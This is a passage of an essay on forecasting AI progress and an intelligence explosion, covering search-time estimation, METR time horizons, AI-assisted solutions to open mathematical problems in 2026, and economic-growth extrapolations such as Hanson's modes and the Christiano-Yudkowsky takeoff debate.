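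Igel and Toussaint make this objection precise. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if every way of shuffling the candidates turns each problem into one that is also in the set. Only 31 of the 65,535 sets that can be formed from the sixteen problems above meet this condition. A set also fails it if the scores of neighbouring candidates can never differ by the full range, which is surely true of bread. For candidates that vary continuously, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorems hold except in a few extreme cases.

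The objection is correct, so the theorem does not make forecasting hopeless. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that knowing real problems are unevenly distributed isn't enough without knowing how they are distributed. He shows that a search's performance is the sum, over all problems, of how well the method does on each problem multiplied by how likely that problem is.

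The baker's method, for instance, takes about 60 loaves if the best amount of each ingredient doesn't depend on the others, and about 500,000 on average if only one recipe works and failed loaves don't help the baker find it. The average across all problems is about 560 loaves if one problem in a thousand is of the difficult second kind, and about 50,000 if one in ten is. The baker can calculate the 60 and the 500,000 from the method, but has to learn from experience how common the difficult problems are.

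Wolpert adds that scientists who test their theories on fresh data also rely on an assumption about the world, one that nobody has managed to state exactly. If resting on an unproved assumption of this kind made a forecast of an intelligence explosion worthless, most of science would be worthless too. The theorem is a reason for forecasters to state their assumptions about the search space and for critics to ask about them.

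### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Most real problems have regularities, and a searcher who knows them can skip most of the possibilities. Yudkowsky's 2008 example was chess, where Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves and Kasparov searched among the patterns that good positions have in common. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by 30, unless the program can discard some. A player who immediately sees that 27 of the moves are pointless has only three to think about.

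Yudkowsky used this to explain an observation by Michael Vassar, who also took part in the discussion. Vassar had observed that people who study chess seem to rise in rank roughly in proportion to the hours they put in, while a search program has to multiply its computing time for each further gain of the same size. Neither gave data on human players, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as evidence.

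Someone with Deep Blue's code and the rules of chess could have estimated quite well how long the machine would take to look a given number of moves ahead. But that estimate would have been useless for predicting how long a player with a better way of choosing moves would take. An AI that improves its own methods may switch to a better one halfway through a search, and a forecast based on its old method would then greatly overestimate how long the search takes.

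### Estimating a tree from a few branches

Forecasts of search time can work very well when the space can be sampled. In *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, Donald Knuth (1975) describes waiting all night for a program to finish, then discovering that it would need about a million centuries. The program used backtracking, which builds a solution one choice at a time and returns to an earlier choice after a dead end. The choices form a tree, and the running time depends mainly on how many points, or nodes, the tree has.

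Knuth's method estimates that number from random walks. In each walk, a program starts at the root of the tree, counts the available choices, picks one at random, and repeats this until it reaches a dead end. Multiplying the counts down to a given level gives an estimate of the number of nodes at that level, and adding up the estimates for all levels gives an estimate of the total.

A small tree might have two branches at the root. If the left branch leads to three dead ends and the right branch to one, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. A walk down the left branch has two choices and then three, so its estimate is 1 + 2 + (2 × 3) = 9. A walk down the right branch has two choices and then one, so its estimate is 1 + 2 + (2 × 1) = 5. The two directions are equally likely, so the average estimate is 7, the actual number of nodes.

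Knuth proved that the average estimate is right for every tree, but a single walk can still be far off. For a puzzle with four coloured cubes that takes 524 checks to search completely, single walks gave estimates between 243 and 1,107. Knuth also warned about rare, huge estimates. If 999 out of a thousand estimates are 1 and the other is 1,000,001, the average is 1,001, but anyone who looked at a few results would conclude that the answer was 1.

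Knuth's largest test concerned the paths that a knight can take on a chessboard without crossing its own track. The first ten walks gave estimates ranging from 311 nodes to 58.7 billion. They averaged 6.7 billion, while the next ten averaged only 0.68 billion. But a run of a thousand walks, which took a computer about 30 seconds, gave 3.12 billion, and the true number turned out to be 3.14 billion. The walks had visited less than one node in 100,000. Knuth says that such a close estimate may have been "unusually good luck", though he usually got the right order of magnitude after ten walks. Vaisman and Kroese (2017), in *Stochastic Enumeration Method for Counting Trees*, note that the estimates can vary so much that the method becomes ineffective.

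The purpose of the knight search was to find the longest path, and the thousand walks didn't help with that. None of them got past level 27 of the tree, and the longest paths, of which there were only eight, were at level 36. So Knuth could use the walks to predict almost exactly how long it would take to search the whole tree, but not to learn about the best solutions in it.

### Predicting from similar problems

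A forecaster can also learn from the running times of similar problems. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Frank Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) tested this on 11 search programs and 35 collections of problems. Some were satisfiability problems, where the program has to decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The researchers described each problem by up to 138 features, including its size, structure and the results of short trial runs, then fitted statistical models to predict running time from those features.

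The running times of a program called Minisat varied by a factor of almost a million on a mixed set of satisfiability problems from competitions. The best model's predictions of these times were typically off by a factor of less than three, which was accurate enough to be useful in practice. Even an earlier, less accurate type of model had helped a system win medals at the competitions by choosing the most promising solver for each problem.

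Knowing the solver and the size of the problem was not enough for such accuracy. On a set of problems from checking computer hardware, running-time predictions that used only features that require no computation, such as size, were typically off by a factor of about 13. Using all the features reduced the error to a factor of about 1.5. The solver was the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from knowing more about the problems.

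These tests are of limited use to a forecaster because the models learned from some problems in a collection and then predicted others from the same collection, so they were never tested on a completely new kind of problem. The most varied collections come closest to such a test, and predictions for them were worse. On a broad mixture of optimisation problems, the best model was off by a factor of about 15 for one solver. For another solver, a simple linear model was so far off on a few unusual problems that its typical error was a factor of 10 to the power of 270 million.

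Hutter and colleagues also stopped any run that reached an hour and, in these tests, recorded its length as one hour. A search that would have needed a century was therefore recorded the same way as one that would have needed 61 minutes. The models had no training data on the true length of very long searches, which matter most for predicting when an open problem will be solved.

### Runs that take far too long

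Running times can vary enormously even for one program on one problem, because many search programs make some choices at random. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, found that extremely long runs were so common that the best-fitting distributions had an infinite mean. Gomes and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran a program repeatedly on a single typical problem. Researchers had at first taken such long runs as a sign that many problems were exceptionally hard, according to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*

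A bad early choice can lead the program into a part of the tree that has no solutions, and the program has to search all of it before going back. Suppose with each extra level of depth, such a dead end becomes half as likely but three times as large. Each level then adds more to the average running time than the one before, so the average grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. Real trees have a finite depth, so the true average is finite, but it depends on a few extreme runs that a small sample will probably miss.

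Even the average search time can be hard to predict if search times have a heavy tail, because one search can take longer than all the others combined. Insurers can rely on averages because no single house fire costs that large a share of the total. If each round of an intelligence explosion had to wait for one particular discovery, the time per round could be as irregular as these search times.

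However, restarting the program with new random choices can remove the heavy tail, as Gomes and colleagues showed. Suppose a run takes one minute half of the time and a million minutes otherwise, so that the average is almost a year. If the program gives up after a minute and restarts, it needs two attempts on average, or two minutes. A longer paper by Gomes and colleagues, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), also found that on harder problems a fair number of successful runs are unusually short, and restarts give a program more chances of getting one. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013) uses a run's early behaviour to predict whether it will be long, so that the program can decide when to stop.

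Many copies of an AI trying different approaches at once would get a similar benefit, because only the first success counts. A search for a single recipe with no hints has no such shortcuts, and restarting it only loses the knowledge of which recipes have failed.

### What a forecaster needs to know about the space

To estimate how long a search will take, a forecaster has to know how often the method will find a good candidate. The share of good candidates in the space is not enough to work this out, because a baker looking for the one right recipe in a million may find it within sixty loaves or only after hundreds of thousands. The forecaster also has to know which regularities the space has and whether the method uses them. To give a range as well as an average, the forecaster needs to know how common very long searches are.

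Knuth got this kind of information by sampling the search tree, and Frank Hutter and colleagues got it from similar problems. Knuth's approach is hard to apply to AI research because nobody can list the candidates. The historical data that Chan and colleagues use are closer to the second approach, and they become less reliable as new designs differ more from those already tested. In an intelligence explosion, new designs could become very different from the tested ones within months.

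## Forecasting how long AI will take to solve a given problem

A forecaster who can't map the solution space can still look for a rough measure of a problem's difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It ranks tasks by that time, measures how far up the ranking each AI system gets, and tracks how this changes from one system to the next.

### From timed experts to a trend

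METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They know as little about the project beforehand as a new hire would. For most tasks, METR records the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Attempts of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours rather than two and a half.

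An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever s is. If h is two hours and s is 1, the agent succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which in this example is half an hour.

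The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. METR's first results, from March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster growth among recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

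Part of the drop from seven months comes from the change in tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

The choice of starting date matters even more. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), counting from November 2026.

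| Trend used | Doubling time | Time to grow fiftyfold | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3 years | late 2029 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 2 years | late 2028 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 16 months | spring 2028 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 20 months | summer 2028 |

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations of this kind, in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Some forecasts of the intelligence explosion use such dates as an input.

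### The longest tasks the test can measure

These extrapolations start from long tasks, where METR's measurements are weakest. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with these tasks are unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too, so GPT-6 Astra's "working week" depends partly on estimates of how long people would take.

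Near the limit, small choices in the analysis have large effects. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimated time horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%, while its estimates for earlier models changed less.

Because time horizons double quickly, even a large error in them shifts a forecast date by only months. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move the date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short,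 and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten also doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour. This may explain some of the rapid growth since 2023, although the November figures show no slowdown on longer tasks.

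A bigger problem for forecasters is that METR's original tasks are tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers. In November METR added some tasks that need judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that its staff could use. Faisal reports that METR judged none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

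Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Faisal's account of the figures, the horizon on real work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay. If it stayed at 33-fold, the correction would be five doublings, or about a year and a half. The comparison may overstate the gap, as Naam discusses, because staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete.

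### Why the trend does not date a single task

Even a perfect trend would describe a collection of tasks, not any particular one. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

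More attempts could raise the share of tasks GPT-5 solved from about half to about two thirds. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have solved 99.9% of the tasks within ten attempts. Whether it could do a particular task depended mostly on something about the task other than its length.

This makes dates uncertain even when a forecaster knows exactly how long people need to do a task. Suppose success follows the curve above with s equal to 1, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The chance that the newest model can do a given task then takes 14 months to rise from 20% to 80%, and two and a half years to rise from 5% to 95%.

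Nobody knows how long an open problem would take a human, because no human has solved it. A hundredfold range in plausible estimates of that time widens the range of forecast dates by two years. GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, that was estimated to take an expert one to three months. At the time, the longest horizons METR had measured were in hours.

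An unlimited time horizon also wouldn't mean that an AI could solve any problem. Ord explains why by comparing the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. A machine that gets through 99% of its hours without a fault fails about once in 100 hours. At 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000 hours. At 100% the time between failures is infinite, but the machine still can't do any job it couldn't do before.

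An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they are. But Ord points out that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, which the test doesn't measure. A forecaster therefore can't infer the date of a mathematical breakthrough from the date when time horizons shoot upwards.

### How long conjectures stay open

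One can instead look at how long similar problems stayed open. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for mathematical conjectures that people still remembered in 2014. The record fitted a curve in which half of the open conjectures are settled every 117 years. A curve of this shape has a constant hazard, which means that an open conjecture has the same chance of falling in any year, however old it is. Here the chance is about 0.6% a year, and

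chance of a solution within t years = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 117)

This gives about 5.8% for ten years, whether the conjecture has been open for a century or was posed last year.

The sample leaves out forgotten conjectures. Many of these were probably resolved so quickly that nobody remembers them as conjectures, in which case a typical new conjecture is more likely to be resolved than the formula implies. Others may have been forgotten because nobody could make progress on them, which would have the opposite effect.

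The fit also averages over very different problems. If some are easy and some nearly impossible, the easy ones are solved first, and a conjecture that has been open for a century is probably one of the hard ones. A constant hazard for the whole list therefore doesn't imply that each conjecture is equally likely to be solved in a given year.

Still, the formula would have seemed reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis until recently. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the formula, 37% of conjectures are still open after 167 years, so the wait from 1859 to 2026 was not unusual.

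### The solutions of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the speed of a fluid to infinity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

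Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Six were still unsolved at the start of 2026. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved that year, the chance that at least two would be solved was about one in 1,900.

An event that unlikely suggests that the model was wrong for 2026. It was fitted to a period when people did the mathematics, and the hazard could stay roughly constant while the supply of mathematicians and methods changed slowly. A new kind of solver can raise the hazard for many problems at once, so their solutions are no longer independent. Ten weeks after OpenAI's result, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog.

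Nobody could have predicted from past solution times when this change would come. A forecaster in 2020 could have allowed for it only by separately guessing when AI would become good enough.

### What people had predicted

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected AI to be able to do each of a list of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050, but AI did so after three years.

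The survey's midpoint was therefore off by 24 years. This is a large error, but a 50% date leaves half the probability for earlier years, so one early success doesn't show that the whole distribution was unreasonable. The respondents were also experts in AI, not in fluid dynamics or number theory.

Expertise in the subject may not have helped. Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970) describes a lecture around 1920 in which David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, predicted when three open problems would be solved. He expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself. He thought the youngest people in the audience might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but that nobody in the room would see a proof that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

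The proof about 2 to the power of √2 came first, in 1930. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven 83 years after Hilbert's death. Hilbert had predicted the reverse order. He understood the problems as well as anyone, but their difficulty depended on methods that nobody had yet invented.

Forecasts of the time horizon have done better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours. By early March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reported to be a working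 week, or about 40 hours. That is at the top of her range and less than twice her central guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Cotra's forecast was easier to make than the survey respondents'. She was looking less than a year ahead and could extrapolate a trend across many models and tasks, where an unexpected success on one task makes little difference. The respondents had to guess when the first success of a particular kind would come, with no earlier successes to extrapolate from.

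### A short run after a long wait

Forecasting how long AI will take to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes means forecasting both how long it will be until somebody has a system that can solve it and decides to use it, and how long the run will then take. The agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, about 0.04% of the 26 years since the Clay Institute offered its prize. Someone who had known in 2010 that the successful run would take 88 hours still could not have predicted its date.

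The length of the run depends partly on how much computing power its owner is willing to use. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. A hundred agents would have needed a year to do the same amount of work, assuming it could be divided perfectly. In practice, searches can't be divided that neatly, and one agent working for a century might never have had the key idea.

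It can also be unclear when the search began. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about unpublished work he and Alpöge had done. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out the time it took to find the method.

Successful runs are also a biased sample, because a time limit excludes the searches that would have taken longer, as it did in the solver tests by Frank Hutter and colleagues. If a company lets its agents work on 100 open problems for up to 100 hours each, and they solve five, a forecaster can't tell from those five times whether the other problems need another week, a better model or an idea that no current system would find. The forecaster also needs data on the 95 failures, which companies have less reason to publish.

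## Extrapolating from earlier accelerations in growth

Some forecasters use world economic output to measure the combined results of humanity's search for solutions, instead of studying individual problems and designs. Output growth has sped up over the long run, and the next acceleration may resemble earlier ones. This method requires no knowledge of the solution space, but it forecasts economic output, which may double on a very different schedule from the quality of AI software.

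### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He treats history as a series of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a steady pace until a faster mode takes over, perhaps because the economy has become large or dense enough to support it. His preferred model has three modes: foraging, farming and industry. For comparison, he adds an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

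| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if the next speed-up is equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152-fold | 2.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | 2.3 weeks |

The last column divides 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each speed-up, but nobody has observed a 6.3-year doubling. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explains the difference by modelling the present as the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry. If 15 years is the true industrial doubling time, growth was only 61 times faster under industry than under farming, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 13 weeks.

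Hanson also tried a model that adds four exponential curves. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson first announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which gave a range of one month to four years.

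The 54 data points make the two-week figure look better supported than it is. They help to estimate the growth rate within each mode, but the forecast depends on the speed-ups between modes, and economic history has only two of those, by factors of 246 and 144. If speed-ups are independent draws from a bell curve on a scale of doublings, the standard formula for predicting a third draw from two gives a 95% range for the next doubling time of about 50 minutes to 12 years. That range includes the possibility of no speed-up at all. Counting animal brains as an earlier mode adds a third speed-up and narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the precision therefore comes from assuming that brains growing over 550 million years and an economy growing over two million years are examples of the same process.

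The method predicts dates less well. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part of the economy gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry would become dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than timing.

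The industrial mode was already under way by 1900, so that test did not involve predicting a new mode. Someone in 1700 who knew the table's first three rows could have tried to predict one. Dividing 909 years by 152 and by 246 gives a next doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years, whereas the economy has doubled every 15 to 19 years in recent decades. The prediction would have been off by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is small for a jump from a doubling time of nine centuries. But this is the only such test available, and it relies on ancient growth rates that scholars worked out much later.

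### Growth that feeds on itself

In another family of models, growth speeds up continuously instead of in steps. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes an influential one that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. More people have more ideas, and better ideas produce more food and goods. While most people live near subsistence, the extra output supports extra people, who have more ideas in turn. In its simplest form, the model is

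dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B)

where y is the population, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, every doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before. Kremer's estimate of B, from a million years of population figures ending in 1960, was 1.22. At that value, each doubling takes 43% as long as the last, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

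The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already calculated such a date in 1960. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that they fitted their curve to 24 estimates of past population. The curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population researcher Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. The 1960 paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

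Shendruk shows that the curve matched the real population until the 1990s. It implied that the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025. But annual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. A margin of error like von Foerster's covers the uncertainty in fitting a curve, but not the possibility that the curve stops applying.

Roodman applied the same kind of equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can change the path of later output. Simulating the equation many times gives a probability distribution instead of a single path. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which makes each doubling take 68% as long as the last. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047.

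Statistical error alone could move that median by 16 years in either direction. Adding three much older estimates of output changes the median to 2041, and also using annual figures after 1950, instead of one per decade, changes it to 2060. The shocks matter far more over long periods. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) includes twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000.

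If the fitted model is correct, the chance that growth never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹, but Roodman's own checks show that the model is incomplete. He repeatedly fitted it to the data up to some date and then simulated the next step. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The doubling completed in 2019 took 19 years, but would have taken 13 on a smooth curve with the same B that ends in 2047. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could collapse as well as take off.

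The early data are also very poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Roodman uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BC by multiplying their figure of four million people by an assumed income of $400 each. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller concedes that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

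The data are too poor to rule out curves that predict very different futures. When Hanson fitted a continuously accelerating curve to his own figures, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far worse than his steps. Roodman's curve fits Roodman's own figures well. Hanson's steps predict a jump to a new steady rate, while Roodman's curve predicts doubling times that keep shrinking without a jump.

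### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This forecast doesn't depend on choosing a curve. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with less than 4% between 2000 and 2019. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", although it would be faster than anything in economic history. If he is right, a government that needs two years to set up an inspectorate would probably have time to do so after seeing the economy grow several times faster than normal.

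AI Impacts checked whether each past doubling of output came after a complete doubling that took at most four times as long. The group found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which errors in the data could easily create or hide an exception.

A comment, apparently by Christiano, on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how fast AI would have to grow to break the rule. Suppose human output is 1, and AI output adds to it and triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total went from about 1 to 2. With a little ordinary growth on top, the total doubles in those four years, and the rule narrowly holds.

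If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people do. By then, total output has grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so the prediction fails. The comment puts the chance of failure at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%.

Hanson's forecast would probably fail the test too, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change. In his example, the transition raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, so the extra growth increases at least fifteenfold in a year. If it keeps increasing that fast and normal growth is 5% a year, the economy grows by about 5% in 2041, 10% in 2042 and more than 100% in 2043. Output would have risen by less than a third in the four years before 2043.

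### Why Christiano expects continuity

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Christiano begins with the idea that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, he argues, somebody will have a slightly weaker one, which should already be worth a great deal. He expects developers, who compete and invest heavily, to build and sell the weaker version as soon as they can.

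Christiano also expected AI's self-improvement to begin at roughly the pace of human research, with later doublings taking perhaps six months and then three. In his example, human researchers take a year to double the quality of AI, and AI working alone would at first take far longer. As the AI improves, its doubling time falls, and it overtakes the humans when that time reaches about a year. For it to overtake them only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, its doubling time would first have had to fall to a month and then a day without anyone making use of it.

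With this argument, a forecaster can start from a speed that is measurable today. Chan and colleagues begin their calculation in much the same way, using the current doubling time of software quality, 4.5 months. But the argument depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for a long time and then changed their minds.

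### The choice of comparison class

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and explained away every exception. He thought Christiano was implicitly comparing AI with mature manufacturing, where many small improvements make a product slightly better each year. He preferred to compare it with the first nuclear reactor, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, yet they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. An AI built with 95% of the necessary ideas might likewise have almost none of the effect of one built with all of them.

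Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or running an economy. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected useful abilities to appear earlier in AI and improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to an ape's brain still led to abilities in a huge range of new fields, so some designs must be close to much more capable ones. His reply relies on a claim about the space of possible designs, and extrapolating from history was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

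Forecasts based only on economic growth face the same difficulty. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and extending that record gives steady growth through this century. Extending Roodman's record from 10,000 BC gives an explosion around 2047. Both are outside views, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which should carry more weight.

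### When the causes change

One way to choose between them is to ask what caused each trend and whether those causes still operate. Economists learned why this matters from the Phillips curve, a pattern in which inflation was high when unemployment was low. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the pattern would break down once people came to expect inflation, and in the mid-1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. In 1976, Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that a pattern observed under one policy can fail under another because people change the behaviour that produced it.

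Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law is a trend produced by human engineers, so it should change once faster minds do the engineering. This extends the critique from policies to researchers. The failure of von Foerster's curve fits the critique well. The curve depended on output turning into more people, but families began having fewer children as they grew richer.

The critique is also a reason not to assume that the recent slowdown will last. If AI systems can replace human workers, people can spend output directly on more AI systems to do research, and the loop that Kremer described could start again without anyone having more children. But a forecaster who accepts this argument is relying on a theory of what causes growth rather than extrapolating.

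Hanson has a partial answer, because his sample consists of occasions when the causes did change. Farming and industry each replaced the way the economy had grown before. He also argued in the 2008 debate that new theories are too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story about self-improving AI, but it gives much less reason to trust a speed-up estimated from two transitions.

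### Where on the trend the threshold lies

Even if a trend continues perfectly, a forecaster may not know at which point on it an important change will come. In the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky pointed to language models, whose average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Nobody could tell from the smooth curve when models would start writing useful code. He argued that someone could have used the curve to date such jumps only if they had already watched the same history unfold on a few other planets.

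If a quantity doubles every year and the threshold could be anywhere within a factor of 1,000, the date is uncertain by about ten years, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

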